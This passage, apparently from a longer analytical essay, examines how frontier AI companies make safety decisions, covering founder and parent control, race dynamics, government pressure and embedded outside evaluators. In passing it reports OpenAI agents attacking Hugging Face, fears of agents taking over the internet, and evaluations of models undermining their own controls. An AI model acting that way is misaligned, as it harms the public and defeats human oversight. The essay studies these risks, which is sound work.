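Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Stopping a training run for several days costs far more than stopping a line for a few minutes, so an AI company might reasonably limit who can pull the cord. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. This count would show some of the quiet influence that defenders describe, as long as the company recorded each challenge before making the decision.

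## Do companies controlled by a founder or a parent decide differently?

OpenAI's staff could reverse Altman's dismissal because the directors could not run the company without them. At Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, a parent company or a founder with enough votes can end a dispute alone. The public record suggests that these companies can change course quickly and that their employees rarely reverse a decision. But people still compete to influence whoever decides. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found the most internal politics at the computer firms with the most dominant chief executives.

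### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The *Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders did not think a single company should control powerful AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

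Alphabet could refuse to give DeepMind independence because it owned the company and paid its bills. It waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that independence made no financial sense to Alphabet after it had invested so much. DeepMind's founders could have resigned and started a new company, but they would have needed someone else to supply the money and computers.

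Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, came to prefer personal influence to formal safeguards. He doubted that an oversight board would make the right choice "when it came to the crunch". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, quotes this remark in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner objects that Hassabis reached this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused him such a board. He also argues that an executive who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency. But OpenAI's experience partly supports Hassabis's doubt, since its board did act in 2023 and lost within five days.

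In April 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other leading AI research team. Google had declared a "code red" a few months earlier because it feared that ChatGPT would hurt its search business. In Google's announcement, Pichai said the merger would speed up progress and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a danger that the merger would reduce.

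Hassabis gained from the merger too, because he took charge of Google's most capable models. Google got a single team that worked closely with its product divisions. The result resembles the bargains Cyert and March described, though no public evidence shows that Hassabis and Google negotiated it that way.

Pichai brought DeepMind even closer to Google in August 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman, and its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Nobody took over Hassabis's title of chief executive. Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on "the big picture".

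*Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers feared the "longstanding firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google replied that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. By then, the new Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), one engineer said that Google usually responds to poor performance with "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of computing power. That would be problemistic search (looking for a fix when performance falls short), set off here by a commercial failure. The change removed a chief executive who had stood between Google's head office and the people building its models, but it does not show that Google loosened any safety rule.

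### A late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

Google had called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the model card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In Google's view, a model that the public could already use did not yet need a full report. Sixty British lawmakers rejected this view in an open letter that August and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public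 can use it, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

Google also said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But the institute received it only after the release, according to a *Time* report cited in the forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Its tests therefore could not have affected the decision to launch. Google's own tests may have been thorough, but for three weeks outsiders had no report to judge them by. Google's executives had the power to wait for the card, and it isn't publicly known which of them decided not to.

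A parent company's control probably doesn't explain the delay. Meta published a similarly brief model card for Llama 4. OpenAI, which has a mission and is overseen by a nonprofit, published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

### The pledge against weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and industry now had common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition.

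They did not mention the promises they were dropping. When the news agency AFP asked about those promises, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter that the new principles raised "more questions than answers" and asked Pichai to explain Google's plans.

Manyika and Hassabis also announced an updated safety framework that day, which covered the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. The same announcement removed the prohibitions. Google would instead assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Turner argues that this is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can argue their way out of it later.

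Almost 15 months later, in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The old pledge might not have prevented the deal, because it covered AI whose main purpose was to injure people, and Google could have argued that Gemini is a general-purpose product.

### Could Google's staff have stopped the Pentagon deal?

Turner spent about two months trying to stop the agreement. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care about losing ten people it could hardly replace, or even one. The obvious candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees indicated they would back him.

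Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. The chief scientist would appoint a review body, and Google's cloud division, which sells such contracts, would get two of its seven seats. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days, and Google's leaders could overrule it. But all the company's AI staff would get a yearly report of when the leaders had overruled it.

Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. One of them referred Turner to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed before anyone told Turner the result.

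Cohen and colleagues would call this a decision by oversight if Google made its choice while the objection was with another team. Alternatively, the policy staff may have known that management had already decided, or had good reasons for rejecting the plan. Turner does not know which. The campaign had a detailed argument and hundreds of supporters, but nobody Google needed is known to have threatened to leave over it. Dean left in August to start a company, with Google as an investor, but Turner notes that no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

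Turner lost this argument and resigned over it, so the account is hardly neutral. But Turner also includes evidence in Google's favor, which makes the account more believable. For example, Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, which suggests that an internal review can still stop a particular project. Under the Pentagon agreement, however, Google may never learn what the military uses Gemini for, so a reviewer would have little to assess. Google accepted that it "can't veto usage", according to Turner's post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026).

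### Why Meta moved away from open weights

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares at ten votes each, and the other 87 shares carry one vote each, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%.

Zuckerberg gave both safety and commercial reasons for publishing the weights of Meta's Llama models. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. He also wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

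A year later he told investors that Meta would continue to share some leading models but might keep others private. He said that some were becoming too big for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and that models approaching superintelligence raised a different set of safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights.

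The safety argument for closed weights is reasonable, because people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But Zuckerberg cited no test showing that a particular Meta model was too dangerous to publish. In both 2024 and 2025, the safety reason he gave also supported what he thought was good for Meta's business, so that reason alone explains little about his decisions.

The people around Zuckerberg had also changed. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The *New York Times* reported the next month that senior members of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed moving to a closed model. A group of them may therefore have proposed the change, but Zuckerberg had hired its leading members and could have overruled them.

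### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and the company had given up that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, by which time Musk had spent more than a year suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI is not known to have explained the change publicly. Unlike OpenAI, xAI was not controlled by a charity, so it did not have to negotiate the change with attorneys general.

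SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk said the aim was to put data centres in space. According to press reports, xAI was also spending about $1 billion a month, so it needed a richer partner. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by then. The company lost their experience, but leaving gave them no way to challenge Musk's control.

Musk's control of xAI shows most clearly in how the company handled the failures of its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions and review changes more strictly. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours in the code around the model. It launched Grok 4 a day after the offensive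 posts, without a safety report.

Six months later, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and less than a week later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. CNN cited an unnamed source who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. If that is right, xAI's staff would have found it hard to argue for stricter limits before the scandal. Each time, xAI quickly addressed the latest failure, as problemistic search predicts, but did not go on to prevent the next failure.

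### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only finish by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

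The ranking is clear, which makes it more useful than a promise to balance every goal. But it governs models' behavior, not executives' decisions, so a rule that a model must accept shutdown does not oblige Microsoft to shut one down. Microsoft also sells other companies' models, so making its own model cautious would probably cost it less revenue than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. The code will be easier to judge once Microsoft has to give up a more capable model to follow it. Microsoft has bypassed a safety procedure before, when it released a version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint safety board.

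### Founder, parent or board with a mission

These forms of control overlap. Musk controls xAI's parent, Alphabet's founders hold about half its votes, and Anthropic's founders gained lasting power when it listed its shares. The table lists each company under the form that best fits the decisions discussed here.

| | Founder | Parent | Board with a mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Meta, xAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI | OpenAI, Anthropic before its listing |
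| Speed | Fast, because few people can object | Fast once the parent's leaders act, but a unit's own proposals can wait for years | Sometimes fast, but OpenAI's restructuring took ten months |
| Who can reverse a decision | Mainly the founder | The parent's chief executive or board | The directors; at OpenAI, staff and attorneys general also forced changes |
| Public record | Founders' statements, filings and leaks | Filings about the whole group, official posts and leaks | Trial testimony for OpenAI; detailed filings and risk reports for Anthropic |

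A founder's power to decide quickly can help or harm safety. Zuckerberg could withdraw a dangerous model as easily as he could launch one, without having to persuade a board, but nobody inside the company can correct him if he misjudges the danger. Some decisions also can't be reversed under any form of control, such as Meta's release of the Llama weights, although the company can still keep its next model closed.

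The Pentagon's demand in early 2026 allows a rare comparison because several companies faced much the same choice. Fortune reported that Google, xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI all accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic refused. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two of the five with a mission-protecting structure. If the one company to refuse had been picked at random, there would still have been a 2 in 5 chance that it was one of those two, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of structure. Anthropic's chief executive may have mattered more than its Trust, which is not known to have played any part.

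The best-documented training pauses of 2026 were also at OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclose more about such decisions than the other four companies. Zuckerberg has testified about social networks, Pichai about Google's search business and Musk about OpenAI, but none of those trials examined how the three men's own companies decide whether an AI model is safe to release. There is far less sworn testimony to compare with these companies' official explanations.

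The lack of public disputes at these companies therefore does not mean that their staff agree. According to Turner, who learned of the Pentagon deal through a Signal group chat, Google never announced it internally. The petition to Dean was also meant to stay private. In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for a union. Nolan reported that Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

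## How far do rivals, investors, governments and evaluators shape the decision?

Resource dependence theory applies to any resource an AI company cannot make for itself, and it helps explain why OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik argued that a supplier has most influence when the organisation badly needs the resource, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and few others could provide it.

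| What a frontier company needs | Who supplies it | How easily the company could replace them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Chip designers, mainly Nvidia, and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google | With difficulty, because new data centres take years to build |
| Capital | Investors, lenders and paying customers | Easily in 2026, when investors were eager |
| Skilled staff | Researchers and engineers | One at a time, but not most of a team at once |
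| Legal permission | Governments and courts | Hardly at all |

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and rents computing power to it. Most rivals don't supply each other, but they compete for the same staff, customers and money, which a company may struggle to get if it falls behind.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Executives often argue that one company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Suppose two invented companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also raises the expected cost of a catastrophe, which is 5 for each company if neither races, 20 each if one does and 30 each if both do. Subtracting that cost gives these payoffs:

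| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (60 against 45) or races (20 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 20 each, although each would have got 45 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

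A law that fined a company more than 20 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. The companies might also both slow down without a law, because they release models repeatedly. If each slows down only as long as the other does, a company that races gains 15 once and loses 25 in every later round. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing and neither expects its next model to give it a permanent lead.

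The dilemma also changes if racing is more dangerous. Suppose the expected harm to each company is 40 when one races and 60 when both do. A lone racer now gets 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 45 it would get if both slowed down. Neither company wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to, because it would get −10 by racing and −20 by slowing down. Each therefore mainly needs proof that the other has slowed down. Executives who believe their own warnings about catastrophe should think they are in this second situation.

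The race argument is also convenient, because a company that wants to grow as fast as possible can use it just as well as one that would prefer to slow down. Anthropic has argued, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. But how fast it comes depends partly on Anthropic, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages its rivals to compete on both.

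One test of a company's sincerity is how much it slows down when its rivals don't have to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve the company's alignment work, and that no incident had prompted it. If the leading companies are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half the gap. Competition therefore limits how long a company can wait, but it does not force every company to go as fast as it can.

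### The calls for a slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought the models of 2026 were capable enough for that research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

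Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet. His case was therefore partly a technical safety argument, although the timing was a forecast.

Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second is harder because, as Amodei noted, some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

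Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to let in evaluators, which supports Amodei's view that a company can pull its rivals towards safer practices. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it has to slow down. A week earlier, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) had called for a more demanding commitment, a joint framework for pacing AI that outsiders could verify.

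Instead, on 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

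Amodei asked for legislation on 30 November. He wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and he wanted government to have the power to block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

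Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". That is 16% to 23% of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The gap is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, since waiting puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must wait too. It is also consistent with a company wanting credit for supporting a law it did not expect to pass.

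### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that only big companies could absorb the fixed costs. If the rules cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

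However, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would have exempted that start-up. The framework covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation (Quartz, 2026). A company just over the revenue limit would still pay 10% in this example, so Sacks's objection applies better to mid-sized challengers than to start-ups. Exempting small companies also creates a risk, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

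The accusation fits some proposals better than others. OpenAI's federal proposal of June 2026 would override state laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal specified this preemption in far more detail than how to measure dangers or who would assess them. In his November essay, Amodei opposes broad preemption and proposes keeping companies liable for harm even if they complied with the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would have little reason to take either position.

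Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a government approval system. This is a fair answer to executives who use the race as an excuse not to slow down. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it.

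### Can investors force a release?

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect investors to prevent a slowdown. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If Anthropic paid that sum evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week whether or not it had a new model to sell.

A company can get through a short delay in training, but a delay of a year or two would be much harder to fund. Investors can then influence the company by refusing to buy more shares, even if the shares they already own carry no votes.

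Anthropic revealed its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had just raised more than $100 billion. The timing fits resource dependence theory, which predicts that a company is freest to disappoint investors when it has plenty of their money. But it may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had also received new evidence that month about the speed of its research. There is no public evidence that an investor forced either Anthropic or OpenAI to release a particular model.

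### What governments can demand

Governments can use their legal approval as leverage, as two attorneys general did when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The US Defense Department put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic in early 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to such weapons partly on technical safety grounds, because he thought current models were not reliable enough.

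The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, received the label and went to court. The company could afford to lose the contract, worth up to $200 million, but the label was more dangerous because it could drive away other customers who worked for the military. Anthropic had many other sources of revenue, so resource dependence helps explain how it could refuse, but not why it did, since Google depended even less on the Pentagon's money and accepted similar terms.

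The relationship was tested again on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to VandeHei and Allen, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first, were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings.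 They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause.

Restricting access partly meets the reported request. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had refused to pause, were still negotiating or had quietly stopped some of the work. The companies took the danger seriously enough to withhold results that would have brought them prestige, so the evidence clearly affected what they published, but its effect on what they continued to research is much less clear.

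The government's legal position is also unclear. In a commentary, LawAI describes some of the government's available powers as legally questionable, unsuited to frontier AI and lacking due process for the companies. LawAI calls for legislation and discusses a bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support the bill, so a company's disclosure about its own model can also influence the government.

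Informal arrangements may favour the companies with the best access to officials. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met leading AI companies in August and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. The White House did not publish the rules, which made smaller companies unhappy.

### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by testing the model. Testing just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

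In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing information that could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate.

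In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects. The table compares these two projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
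| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The risks of Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
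| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |

Redactions do less harm when evaluators can describe what is missing, because readers then know how much they are taking on trust. METR is allowed to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and Apollo Research is allowed to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. None of the four evaluator organisations could read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask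 to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. A company can therefore use a weaker shared standard to retreat from its own stronger promise.

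Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and decline to renew the arrangement. But the company also depends on its evaluators for credibility. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so METR would be hard to replace if it quit and publicly explained why.

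Evaluators could also help slow the race, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the more dangerous version of the game, each company would slow down if it were sure the other had. A trusted evaluator could confirm that both had slowed down without revealing their secrets, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down.

### Giving evidence more weight

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose one for frontier AI companies in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors could examine the models, surrounding systems such as monitoring and security, or how executives make decisions. The European Union's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage serious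 risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

Experience in other industries supports internal audit fairly well. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud and reported it to the board's audit committee. AI companies have had failures that routine checks should catch. Anthropic, for example, went eleven months without its biological-weapons filters on contractors' conversations. But auditors can find it hard to stay independent in a company dominated by its founders. They would also have to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between annual audits.

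Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner, recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would also state who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, and Britain introduced similar personal responsibility for senior bankers in 2016. Large companies can therefore name a responsible person, but it is harder to show how much these rules improved decisions.

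A named owner may also become too cautious or take the blame for other people's mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by its outcome.

They also want someone to challenge each decision before the owner makes it, and that person's pay must not depend on the decision going ahead. The challenge has to reach the person making the decision, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard of the objection. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

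A written challenge would have helped only if those officials had been obliged to read and answer it. The same applies to an AI company, where testers' concerns can be left out of the summary that reaches the chief executive. A company could publish how many of its decisions were changed by a challenge without revealing its research or slowing down, so competition is little excuse for waiting until rivals do the same.
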